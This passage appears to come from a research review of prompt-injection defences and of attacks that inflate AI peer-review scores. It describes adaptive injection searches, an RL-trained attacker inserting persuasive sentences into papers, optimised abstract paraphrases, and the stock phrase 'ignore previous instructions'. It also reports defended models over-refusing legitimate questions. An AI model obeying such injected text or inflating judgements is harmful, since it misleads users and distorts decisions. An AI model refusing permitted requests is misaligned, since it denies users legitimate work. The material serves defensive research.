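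Walter and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, in which a genetic algorithm repeatedly rewrote the injected text to get past the defence. It succeeded in 15% of cases against SIC and in 49% against the next best defence. Many of the successful texts used no imperatives. Some described a workflow as part of a benchmark, some imitated an official policy notice, and some reported an invented error that the agent could fix by visiting the attacker's page. These texts still direct the agent towards an action, so they resemble the restructuring email used against ChatGPT more than a reworded abstract. But they show that a filter built to find imperatives can miss even an instruction-style attack.

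Walter and colleagues expect that their defence "is circumventable for e.g. data-only injection attacks". They say CaMeL, a system that tracks how data flows through an agent, has the same limit.

Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters that reads the user's request and the outside text and returns the text without any injection. They state the assumption behind it plainly: injections vary a great deal, but "they are all commanded by imperative sentences". The filter can't simply delete every imperative, because a user may ask an agent to read an email that contains a to-do list. They therefore train it on examples of what to keep. If u is the user's request and x is the outside text, the training loss is

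L = −log p(x_clean | u, x)

where x_clean is the original text before the researchers added a command to it. When they added none, x_clean is the same as x, and the filter learns to copy the text word for word. A persuasive abstract with no command in it is an input of that kind, so copying it unchanged is the correct output.

The table shows attack success rates from Wang and colleagues for agents running on GPT-4o. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the malicious tool call. The second benchmark, InjecAgent, contains about a thousand simulated tool calls. Its plain attack is a bare command, and its emphatic attack is a forceful demand to ignore earlier instructions, followed by the same command.

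| Defence | AgentDojo, command posing as an important message | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 25.9% | 33.8% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 31.8% | 22.7% |
| Sandwich prompting | 21.8% | 12.1% | 14.0% |
| DataFilter | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped nearly every emphatic command but almost none of the plain ones, which suggests that it reacts more to stock phrases than to commands themselves. DataSentinel was nearly perfect in its developers' own tests but made little difference in this comparison. DataFilter did best, but its developers ran the comparison and left out optimised attacks.

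### How well current models resist commands

Developers also build resistance into the models they sell. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, and in the SecAlign experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a simple command to ignore earlier instructions worked on the model only 1% of the time. They couldn't test their optimised attacks on it because those need access to the model's weights.

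Models released since then still follow many embedded instructions. Most leading models followed ICML's hidden instruction to include two phrases, although a model may be more likely to include an odd phrase than to inflate a score. GPT-5-mini mostly resisted general demands for praise, but not commands aimed at a specific field of the review form. The restructuring email often worked on ChatGPT. In an experiment without defences, Walter and colleagues' genetic algorithm succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 75% of cases.

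Crude commands thus seem to fail against the better models, but commands that fit the task or that an attacker has refined over many attempts often succeed. Models from late 2026 may resist better than those tested.

### SafeReview: training an attacker and a reviewer together

Xin and colleagues adapted this kind of training to peer review. Their method, SafeReview, sets an attacker model against a reviewer model. The attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads a paper and writes 8 to 12 instruction-style sentences, which the researchers insert into the paper, for example after the abstract or before the conclusion. They prompt the attacker to draw reviewers' attention to novelty, rigour, experiments and practical impact, and to present any weaknesses as minor. The reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, simulates four reviewers and averages their ratings.

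The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out different texts and becomes more likely to write those that earn a high reward. For each paper the reward is

r = λ_rank (ρ_orig − ρ_adv) + λ_rating (s_adv − s_orig)

The first bracket is the drop in rank correlation between the AI reviewer's scores and the human ones over a batch of papers, and the second is the score shift. The two λs set the weight of each. Suppose both λs are 1, the inserted sentences raise the flood paper's score from 4 to 6, and the correlation in its batch falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The reward is 0.10 + 2 = 2.10.

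The attacker writes eight candidate insertions for each paper, and the training compares their rewards. If the rewards average 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50, an insertion with a reward of 2.10 is two standard deviations above the average, and the training makes the attacker more likely to write similar ones.

The researchers then train the reviewer on these attacks. They give it the attacked paper p′ along with two reviews that it wrote earlier. The preferred review, y⁺, is the one it gave the clean paper. The rejected review, y⁻, is the one it gave the attacked paper. The loss, averaged over all such pairs, has the same form as SecAlign's:

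L = −log σ( r_θ(p′, y⁺) − r_θ(p′, y⁻) )

r_θ(p′, y) = β log( π_θ(y | p′) / π_ref(y | p′) )

π_θ(y | p′) is the probability that the reviewer in training would write review y on reading the attacked paper, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, which is 0.1 here, controls how strongly a change in probability counts. This r_θ is separate from the attacker's reward r.

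In the flood example, y⁺ is the review that gave a 4 and y⁻ is the one that gave a 6. At first the two copies of the reviewer are identical, so both values of r_θ are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowers that of y⁻ by 15, the values become 0.5 and −1.5. Their difference is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The reviewer is then more likely than before to write y⁺, even though its input still contains the injected sentences.

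The attacker then trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle runs three times. During training, Xin and colleagues omit any warning about injections from the reviewer's system prompt, so that the resistance has to come from the model's weights.

The researchers reward the attacker for raising the score by any means, so the reward itself doesn't depend on instructions. Their method does depend on them, because of the attacker's prompt and the way the attack is inserted into the paper. Since the attack is added to an existing paper, the researchers always have a clean version whose review can serve as the right answer. With two wordings of an abstract, they would first have to decide what review both should receive.

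### What SafeReview achieved

Xin and colleagues trained on 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024, half of them accepted and half rejected, and tested on 1,286 papers from a separate collection. In the table, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are the false positive and false negative rates, measured against the human decisions. The trained Qwen3-4B attacker generated all the attacks.

| Condition | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Rank correlation with humans |
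|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.1% | 45.9% | 0.366 |
| Attack, no defence | 48.3% | 25.9% | 0.354 |
| Attack, warning in the system prompt | 43.6% | 29.2% | 0.365 |
| Attack, one-shot training | 40.5% | 37.5% | 0.343 |
| Attack, SafeReview | 38.2% | 33.7% | 0.409 |

One-shot training uses the same preference loss on a fixed set of attacks, without the repeated rounds. These figures aren't fully consistent across the paper. For example, another table lists SafeReview's wrong acceptances as 39.1%.

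SafeReview protects only partially, even against the type of attack it trained on. The attack raised wrong acceptances by 18 percentage points, and SafeReview removed about 10 of them. One-shot training removed nearly 8, so the repeated rounds of training added only about 2. Against the same attacker before its reinforcement learning, one-shot training did slightly better than SafeReview (38.9% versus 41.2%).

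The attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 8 points. On clean papers, SafeReview found more of the papers that deserved acceptance than the original reviewer did, but a smaller share of its acceptances were correct. This implies that it accepts more undeserving papers even when nobody is attacking. Its ranking of clean papers hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.365 against 0.366.

Much of the movement in the table looks like a general rise and fall in scores. The share of deserving papers accepted exceeds the share of undeserving papers accepted by 24 points with no attack, 26 with the attack and no defence, and 28 with SafeReview. The attack therefore made the reviewer more lenient but had little effect on its ability to tell the two groups apart, and SafeReview made it stricter again.

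This matters less when every paper carries an attack, as in this test, than when only a few do. A conference with a fixed number of places could raise its threshold to offset a uniform rise in scores, but if only a few authors cheated, their papers would overtake honest ones. Xin and colleagues say they set the threshold to accept the top 33% of papers, which should have offset a uniform rise. But without a defence the reviewer accepted 48.3% of the undeserving papers and 74.1% of the deserving ones, so it must have accepted far more than a third overall, perhaps because many papers tied at the threshold.

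SafeReview's most impressive figure is its rank correlation of 0.409 under attack, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. It is higher than the correlation on clean papers, and an attack shouldn't make a reviewer more accurate. The researchers stopped each round of training after 30 steps because results were best there, and they report the same 0.409 for that point, compared with about 0.39 after 40 steps. In a separate test with Prompt Guard 2, the undefended reviewer's correlation under attack was 0.414, higher than SafeReview's. The improvement may be real, but it seems to be about as large as the differences between set-ups.

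### The comparisons with SecAlign and Prompt Guard 2

Xin and colleagues also list SecAlign as a competing defence. It and one-shot training have the same rank correlation, 0.343, and the same wrong acceptance rate in the paper's text, 42.2%. They are probably the same model under two names, because SecAlign consists of preference training on a fixed set of attacked inputs, which is also how Xin and colleagues built their one-shot version. If so, the paper compares SafeReview with only one trained alternative. It also doesn't test SecAlign's original recipe, which uses commands unrelated to the task.

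For Prompt Guard 2, the researchers split each paper into short windows, took the highest injection probability from any window, and gave the paper the minimum rating if that probability exceeded 0.5. Wrong acceptances fell to 10.6%, but wrong rejections rose to 88.1% and the rank correlation dropped to 0.270. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased wrong rejections further, to 93.8%, which is strange because a higher threshold should flag fewer papers.

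These rates are a poor measure of the detector because every paper in the test contained an injection, so flagging it was correct. A perfect detector combined with this penalty would have rejected every paper, with no wrong acceptances and 100% wrong rejections. However, Xin and colleagues say that the classifier blocks papers whether or not they contain an injection, and they attribute this to the length of the documents. Taking the maximum over many windows could easily have that effect. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of clean windows, each independently, it would flag more than half of clean papers with 40 windows each.

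### Remaining effects and confident writing

The trained attacker could still raise SafeReview's scores. Papers that humans had rated just below the usual acceptance level gained 0.24 points on average, and the decision flipped for 30.4% of them. The weakest papers gained 0.23 points, and the decision flipped for 18.0%. Some of these flips are probably noise, because SafeReview's scores vary between runs on the same paper. Xin and colleagues report a variance of 0.30 (a standard deviation of about half a point), up from 0.24 before the training. Disagreement between the four simulated reviewers stayed almost the same in this analysis, with a variance of 0.319 against 0.315.

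The SafeReview defence also reduced wrong acceptances when a different attacker of the same type, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote the injected sentences. Wrong acceptances fell from 42.6% to 37.0%, but wrong rejections rose from 29.5% to 34.4%.

In an example that shows SafeReview at its best, the undefended DeepReviewer-14B rated a clean paper 4.0 and criticised it as unclear and tested only on a toy problem. With the injected sentences added, the rating rose to 6.5 and the review praised the clear writing. SafeReview rated the attacked paper 4.75 and again criticised it for not explaining a central part of its method.

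Xin and colleagues also checked whether this training had made the reviewer mark down confident writing. They reasoned that accepted papers tend to be more assertive, so a reviewer with that bias would do worse on them. Under attack, the rank correlation among accepted papers was 0.013 without the defence and 0.154 with it, which they take as strong evidence that the bias is absent.

The evidence is weaker than that. Rank correlation wouldn't register a penalty that fell equally on all accepted papers. Their average rating did drop, from 5.83 to 5.58, further below the 6.46 that human reviewers had given them. Rejected papers dropped slightly more, from 5.43 to 5.10, so SafeReview may just be stricter with everyone. Accepted and rejected papers also differ in much more than tone. To isolate the effect of confident writing, the researchers would have to give the reviewer a confident and a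 plain version of the same paper.

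## Why robustness to instructions may not carry over

Training can make a model much better at ignoring injected commands and leave it no better at judging a flattering abstract. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. A trained defence learns whatever separates attacked from clean examples in its training data, and that may be a surface cue such as a stock phrase.
2. Semantic perturbations lack that cue.
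3. A model can ignore a command in a document at no cost, but an evaluator has to use the document's claims.
4. The text alone often doesn't settle whether a claim is inflated.

### Surface cues in the training data

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If z is the label of a training example (attack or benign) and φ(x) is a surface feature of its text x, they expect the model to learn a shortcut when

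I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(semantic intent(x); z)

In correctly labelled data, no feature can predict the label better than intent, because intent determines the label completely. But a model can still learn another feature instead if it predicts the label equally well. If every attack in the training set contains a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", the phrase predicts the label as well as intent does, and training doesn't push the model to learn intent, which is the harder of the two.

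They looked for such shortcuts by giving harmless text to Llama 3 and Mistral models, with and without StruQ or SecAlign training. In one test, they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. The table shows how often the models refused each question when both came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Defence | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
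|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models had apparently learned to distrust whatever came later in the prompt. This is only limited evidence against the defences, because they are trained to ignore unrelated questions after the main task, and the question here was legitimate only because the user asked it. Still, SecAlign's developers seem to have recognised the risk, since their later version, Meta-SecAlign, puts the training injections at random positions.

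Another test used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 18 of them, compared with 8 for the undefended model. The largest increase for any fine-tuned model was 12 percentage points, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50% in false refusals, comes from a separate classifier called Lakera Guard. It flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words, but the two sets contained different prompts. When the researchers removed the trigger words, Lakera Guard still flagged 47.7%, so the words account for only about 11 points. Removing them had a larger relative effect on Prompt Guard 2, whose rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%.

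Li, Yu and colleagues also report that the defences reduce accuracy on topics outside their training data. However, five of the six average accuracies they give as evidence match the averages from the paired-question test, so the drop may come largely from models refusing to answer the second question.

All of these tests measure false refusals, not missed attacks. They show that a surface cue can be enough to trigger a defence, but the argument depends on the defence doing little when the cue is absent. The tests don't establish this, because a model could in principle react both to stock phrases and to real manipulation.

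### Defences that miss unfamiliar commands

*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on missed attacks. In its example of Meta-SecAlign's training, a user asks a true-or-false question about a weather forecast, and the attacker injects a command to do a multiplication. The right response is "True" and the attacker's is "98". A model can learn to avoid "98" just because it is unrelated to the forecast. But real attackers often want a plausible wrong answer, such as a recommendation for their own product instead of a better one.

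Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of attacks similar to its training examples from 89.4% to 1.4% on Llama 3.1. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, it only reduced the rate from 83% to 45%. In both cases, an attack counted as successful if the model followed the injected command.

LocalAlign replaces the easy training examples with harder ones. It asks the model for a command that stays on the user's topic but needs a different answer, such as whether the forecast suggests rain, to which the answer is "False". Training then gives more weight to the examples where the model is closest to failing. For each example it computes a margin m, and from that a coefficient β, which sets the strength of the preference training:

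m = log π(y_correct | x) − log π(y_target | x)

β = β₀ exp( λ tanh( (μ − m) / σ ) )

π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. Gong and colleagues set β₀ to 0.1 and λ to 1. An example with a margin one standard deviation below average then gets a β of 0.21, while one with a margin equally far above gets 0.05.

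With this training, the success rate on Qasper fell to 7%. It was 27% when the researchers kept the rest of the method but used the standard training examples. Meta-SecAlign had therefore learned something narrower than "ignore commands in the data", and better examples accounted for much of the improvement.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on more example injections may not help. They compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections for AI agents. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They trained agents on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the agent to act as it would on clean inputs. They then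 attacked the agents with three methods absent from the training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of these methods hijacked.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

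The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results suggest that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor predictor of the protection it gives. They don't show that training on more attacks generally makes agents easier to hijack, let alone that these agents became worse than untrained ones.

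He and colleagues suspect that both attackers mostly reworded a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. To check, they had an LLM describe how each injection works and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks that weren't used to make it. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20. Their own attacker, which is rewarded for successful strategies not yet on the list, reached about 0.60. Agents trained on its attacks did better in all four settings, with 1 to 8 of the 40 tasks hijacked, although its collection of attacks was also the largest on both models.

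These results suggest that variety helps a defence to generalise. But every strategy in the study is meant to divert an agent to a different task. If defences can miss unfamiliar kinds of command, it would be optimistic to assume they work on text with no command.

### What a reworded abstract has in common with the attacks

The reworded flood abstract contains no stock phrase or second task, and it appears where an abstract should. It also changes the output only slightly. Gong and colleagues argue that wrong answers close to the right one are the hardest to defend against, and a review that gives a 6 instead of a 4 is close in this sense. Their direct evidence is weak, however. Across 6,133 examples, the distance between the attacker's answer and the right one correlated at −0.22 with the model's likelihood of giving the attacker's answer, which explains about 5% of the variation.

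Injected instructions and inflated abstracts might still share some cues. Xin and colleagues asked their attacker for "generic but strong language", and authors who oversell their work also use strong language. A reviewer that learned to discount such language might also mark down an inflated abstract. But the prompt also told the attacker not to summarise the paper, so the injected sentences contain little about its subject. The reviewer could have learned to skip generic sentences, in which case an inflated abstract full of specific terms about rivers and floods would get through.

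### An evaluator has to use the document

An AI reviewer can ignore a command to recommend acceptance without losing anything, but if it ignored the abstract, it would miss the authors' account of what they did and why.

Discarding suspicious text makes an agent less useful, even when the text does contain a command. He et al. tested Prompt Guard on a Qwen3-4B agent, using injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. The classifier reduced hijackings from 46% to 0.2%. But it discarded every document it flagged, and the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 32% without any defence. An agent with PIPETTE's training completed 58%, because it had learned to ignore the injection and still use the text around it.

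This training depends on knowing which words to ignore. For each token y that the agent produces, the method computes

r = log [ π(y | H′, z⁺) / π(y | H′, z⁻) ]

H′ is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection. The texts z⁺ and z⁻ both quote the injection, but z⁺ tells the agent to ignore it and z⁻ tells the agent to obey it. Training rewards tokens that are more likely under z⁺ than under z⁻. A reworded abstract contains no injected instruction to quote, and it would be wrong to train the agent to ignore the abstract.

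Gong and colleagues likewise argue, in the case of LocalAlign, that different data should lead to different responses, so they restrict the training to wrong answers that directly answer an injected command. This keeps the model useful, but it also means the training never penalises the model for changing its answer because the same evidence was presented more persuasively.

An AI reviewer might be able to ignore part of a document safely, for example by judging soundness from the methods and tables alone and using the abstract only for orientation. This would help against a change confined to the abstract, but less against an attack like that of Yang and colleagues, who revised most of a paper's prose. It would also help less with scores for novelty and presentation, which depend on that prose.

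### Inflated claims are hard to recognise

Judging whether a claim is inflated can be like detecting a lie, which is the comparison OpenAI made for the restructuring email. OpenAI also reports that "AI firewalls", which classify text before it reaches an agent, don't usually catch attacks like that email. It gives the example of a customer who says a refund never arrived. The customer could send the same message whether or not the refund had arrived, and only the payment records can show which is true.

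The comparison fits false data best. If the flood paper listed twelve test rivers instead of two, the reviewer would need the team's records to discover this. An overclaim is often easier to check, because "reliable on any river" conflicts with a methods section that lists two rivers. Rewording leaves all the evidence in place, so a careful reader could reach the original score without deciding whether any sentence is inflated. The difficulty of recognising inflated claims therefore matters more for a filter, which has to label the text, than for a reviewer, which only has to score the paper.

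### Could training on commands teach a model to discount persuasion?

The sentences injected in SafeReview's training are partly persuasive, so a reviewer that learns to disregard them might also learn to discount persuasion in general.

One result gives this some support. The attack made the four simulated reviewers agree almost completely, usually with all four giving a 6, and the standard deviation of their ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09 on average. SafeReview brought it back to 0.78, which suggests that the reviewers were again responding to the paper instead of giving a shared verdict. But Xin and colleagues measured this on 140 papers where the defence had succeeded, so some recovery was expected.

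An experimenter could distinguish a general habit from narrower effects by giving the trained reviewer three versions of the flood paper: the original, the one with the reworded abstract, and one that reports tests on ten more rivers. The scores below are invented to show the possible patterns.

| What the training taught | Original | Reworded abstract | Ten more rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to skip commands | 4 | 6 | 7 |
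| To be stricter with every paper | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| To respond less to any change | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| To discount persuasion | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |

Only the result in the last row would support the objection. A stricter reviewer would also give the reworded paper a lower score, and a smaller score shift could come from a reviewer that no longer responds to the evidence.

### Could stronger models see through it?

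Stronger models might infer what a text is meant to achieve and take that into account, as an experienced editor does. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a human, though it adds that relying on one won't always be feasible or affordable.

Existing comparisons between models mostly concern commands. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted commands in passages that models used to answer questions. The commands fitted the context and told the model, for example, to insert a phishing link or report a false system failure. Another LLM judged whether the model had complied. Qwen3-4B complied in 86% of cases, the larger Qwen3-30B in 85%, Gemini 3 Pro in 83%, GPT-5 in 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. General ability doesn't explain all of this variation, since Gemini 3 Pro complied almost as often as Qwen3-4B despite being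 far more capable. GPT-4o mini complied in 76% of cases, although it had resisted nearly all the crude commands in the SecAlign experiments, so its training seems to have protected it mainly against crude attacks.

In peer review, Xin and colleagues found that their injected sentences raised the average score GPT-5.4 gave by 0.61 points and the average Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave by 2.17. But on papers without injections, GPT-5.4 agreed less with human reviewers than Gemini did (a rank correlation of 0.255, against 0.365), so a model that is hard to sway isn't necessarily a good judge. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and may behave differently.

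If stronger models do recognise and discount persuasion, rewording should change their scores less, while real improvements should still raise them. The same sentence of praise should also raise the score less when it comes from the paper's authors than when it comes from an independent group that repeated the experiment, which would be a sign that the models are inferring motives.

### Could a defence compare intentions instead of wording?

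In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) built a detector that compares tasks rather than wording. An LLM reduces the operator's instructions and the incoming text to tasks of two to five words, such as "send email". It then labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the authorised ones, and the detector reports an injection if any task is unrelated. An attacker can rephrase a request for a password in many ways without changing the task.

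PromptSleuth works well against commands. Running on GPT-5-mini, it missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on its developers' own benchmark and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs. On AgentDojo, it missed 3.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of clean inputs. DataSentinel missed 66.7% of attacks on the developers' benchmark and 48.8% on AgentDojo. The developers' benchmark includes emotional appeals, flattery and threats, but in the examples given, each of these leads up to a command.

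PromptSleuth would probably reduce a reworded abstract to something like "describe flood forecasting method", which is related to reviewing a paper about flood forecasting, so it would have nothing to flag. It might even pass an explicit request for a good review, because recommending acceptance is also related to reviewing. Wang, Zhang and Gu trace some of their missed attacks to a similar problem, in which the LLM treats "send an email" and "write an email" as the same task. PIPETTE also trains agents to check that each action serves the user's goal, and giving a paper any score passes that check.

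Because PromptSleuth compares intentions, it would probably flag reworded abstracts about as often as the originals. If it protected against semantic perturbations, it would flag the reworded ones more often. A detector could look for a different intention, such as raising the paper's score, but nearly every abstract is written with that aim.

### Two direct tests with planted falsehoods

Two studies tested defences against injected commands on text that contains no commands. Geng and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model answers from retrieved passages. They planted either a command or false information supporting a wrong answer. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by an LLM. PISanitizer and PromptArmor try to remove injections, PIGuard is a classifier, and SecAlign++ is another name for Meta-SecAlign.

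| Defence | Planted command | Planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 10% | 67% |
| SecAlign++ | 5% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 30% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 49% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 29% | 44% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 74% |
| PIGuard | 21% | 81% |

Most of the defences that worked against commands did much less against falsehoods. PIGuard more than halved the success rate of commands and had no effect on falsehoods. An eighth defence, Attention Tracker, stopped nearly every attack but left the model unable to answer any clean question.

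Geng and colleagues conclude that all the defences are ineffective here, which is a little too strong. DataSentinel cut the success rate of falsehoods by 37 percentage points, though it may have reacted to something else unusual about the planted passages, and it also reduced correct answers on clean passages from 91% to 80%. SecAlign++ cut the rate by 23 points, but some of that could be due to a different underlying model. The undefended model was Qwen3-4B, whereas Gong and colleagues found a released version of Meta-SecAlign only for Llama 3.1 and had to train the Qwen version themselves.

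Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on three of PIArena's datasets, including Natural Questions. On average, planted falsehoods succeeded 60.0% of the time without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. LocalAlign had cut the success rate of most attacks with commands to below 10%, so very little of its protection carried over to planted falsehoods.

Both studies tested false data, not rewording or reframing, which could be easier or harder to resist. Rewording should be easier to resist in that the reviewer of a reworded paper still has all the original evidence, whereas a model that reads a false passage often can't tell which source is right. But it could be harder to resist because a reworded abstract may not contradict anything, while a falsehood may conflict with the other passages or with what the model already knows.

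### Not guaranteed, unlikely or impossible

One hypothetical AI reviewer deletes every command from a paper and then trusts the abstract. Another bases its score on the evidence and gives the abstract little weight. Both give a 4 to the copy of the flood paper with the hidden command, so a test with commands wouldn't distinguish them. But the first gives the reworded copy a 6, while the second still gives it a 4. Success against commands therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to semantic perturbations. This conclusion depends only on the example, so it holds even if some of the four premises are wrong.

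How likely robustness is to carry over depends on which of the two reviewers training tends to produce. The premises give reasons to expect the one that trusts the abstract, and the tests with planted falsehoods also suggest this. Testing whether robustness extends to rewording and reframing would require measuring how much they shift the same model's scores before and after training against commands, and checking that the model still responds to better evidence.

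Transfer remains possible, because training against commands might sometimes produce a reviewer that relies on the evidence. This seems more plausible when the training attacks are varied and many of them use praise as well as orders, since checking claims against the evidence could then be simpler to learn than a separate response to each trick.

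## Experiments on rewording and reframing scientific papers

AI reviewers often give a paper a higher score after edits that contain no instruction. The gain is usually a few tenths of a point when a model rewrites the paper once, but it can exceed a full point when an attacker keeps revising the paper using the reviewer's scores as feedback. The reviewers were general-purpose models following a conference's review instructions. Nobody had trained them to resist injected commands or filtered the papers beforehand. The results therefore show how much rewording and reframing change an undefended reviewer's scores, but not whether a defence such as SafeReview would reduce the effect.

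### Changing characters, words and sentences

The smallest edits come from older attacks on text classifiers, such as TextFooler's synonym replacement. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied such attacks to papers from PeerRead, a public collection of manuscripts and reviews. (This is not the Lin who counted the hidden prompts.) They altered characters, words or sentences in the passages that most influence an AI reviewer, and found that this could raise scores. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by at least one point. They also had 31 master's and doctoral students judge the quality of AI reviews and test how noticeable the edits were.

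A typing error can't make a paper better, so if character swaps consistently improve its reviews, the reviewer must be making a mistake. Gains from synonyms are harder to interpret because TextFooler's replacements often changed the meaning. An author who also wants to impress human reviewers is unlikely to add misspellings, so later studies moved on to fluent rewriting.

### Optimised paraphrases of the abstract

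Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, searched for higher-scoring wordings of the abstract and left the rest of the paper alone. The test set had 128 preprints for each of five AI conferences. Each preprint used the conference's template but had not been accepted there, and the AI reviewer had given it less than half the maximum score. The search runs as follows:

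1. An attacking model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
2. A filter discards any paraphrase that an automatic measure rates as too different from the original, or whose perplexity is more than 1.2 times as high.
3. The AI reviewer scores the paper eight times with each remaining paraphrase, and the attack averages the scores.
4. The attacking model reads the paraphrases with their scores and writes eight new ones that should score higher.
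5. After 32 rounds, the attack keeps the paraphrase with the highest average.

The search for optimised paraphrases takes about 2,000 reviews per paper. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On ICLR's ten-point scale, the original papers averaged 4.2 and ordinary paraphrases 4.6. Optimised paraphrases averaged between 5.2 and 6.4, depending mainly on the attacking model. Most of the gain therefore came from the search, not from rewording alone.

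Noise can also inflate the result of a search like this. Even if wording had no effect, the highest of some 250 noisy averages would probably beat the original score. Scores from a different AI reviewer avoid this problem, because the search never used them. The original papers scored 2.7, averaged over the conferences. The optimised versions scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers, so about a third to three-fifths of the gain carried over to other models. The rest may be noise or depend on quirks of a single model.

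Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with their originals and rated how well they kept the original meaning, from 0 to 2. Optimised and ordinary paraphrases both averaged about 1.7. Kaneko's experiment is therefore the cleanest test of rewording alone, although the students judged only meaning and naturalness, not merit.

The written reviews did not become noticeably more positive as the scores rose, so an editor who read both might notice that they didn't match.

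### Three ways to rewrite an abstract

Li and colleagues also changed only the abstract, but they allowed changes beyond paraphrase. Of their 100 papers, 40 had been rejected from ICLR 2025, 40 were AI-written papers rejected from Agents4Science (a 2025 conference for AI-generated research), and 20 had appeared in the journal *Nature Communications*. The reviewers were GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each attack ran for five rounds, each starting from the best abstract so far. A round usually had four candidate abstracts, with six reviews per candidate. Optimising one abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

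The best of three strategies for each paper (rewording, rewriting from a summary, or mild overclaiming) produced a statistically significant gain for about 38% of the 80 rejected papers. Three tests at the 5% level would falsely show a gain for at most 15% of papers, so most of these gains should be real. The looser success rate of over 60% is much weaker evidence, because the best of three new batches of reviews would beat the first batch up to 75% of the time even if the paper were unchanged.

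Among the successes, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages exclude papers on which the attack failed, so the typical gain across all papers was smaller. Success rates generally fell when the new abstract was judged using a different model or review prompt, but the gains among successes stayed about the same size. This is partly because a gain must be sizeable to pass the significance test and count as a success.

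More than half of the attacks succeeded on papers that the AI reviewer had initially rated below 4, compared with fewer than 30% on papers rated from 4 to 7. Li and colleagues tried only the rewriting strategy on *Nature Communications* papers. It succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash, with an average gain of 0.66. With GPT-5.4 Mini it succeeded on 5%, or one paper out of 20, which is no more than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the results were weaker because journal papers are longer, so the abstract made up only about 1.5% of a journal paper, compared with 3.5% of a conference paper.

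### Higher soundness scores without more fluent prose

Li and colleagues found that the attack raised the AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution more than their scores for presentation, which suggests that the reviewers weren't simply rewarding better prose. The review form defines soundness by the quality of the methods and how well the evidence supports the claims, and the attack changed neither the methods nor the evidence. The abstracts didn't become more fluent either, as measured by perplexity under an older language model, GPT-2 XL. The rewriting strategy, which worked best, made abstracts slightly less fluent, and the other two made little difference.

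This matters because a committee can easily discount a high presentation score, but it will take a high soundness score as a judgement of the experiments. If a new abstract raises the soundness score, the reviewer seems to be judging the research partly by how the abstract describes it.

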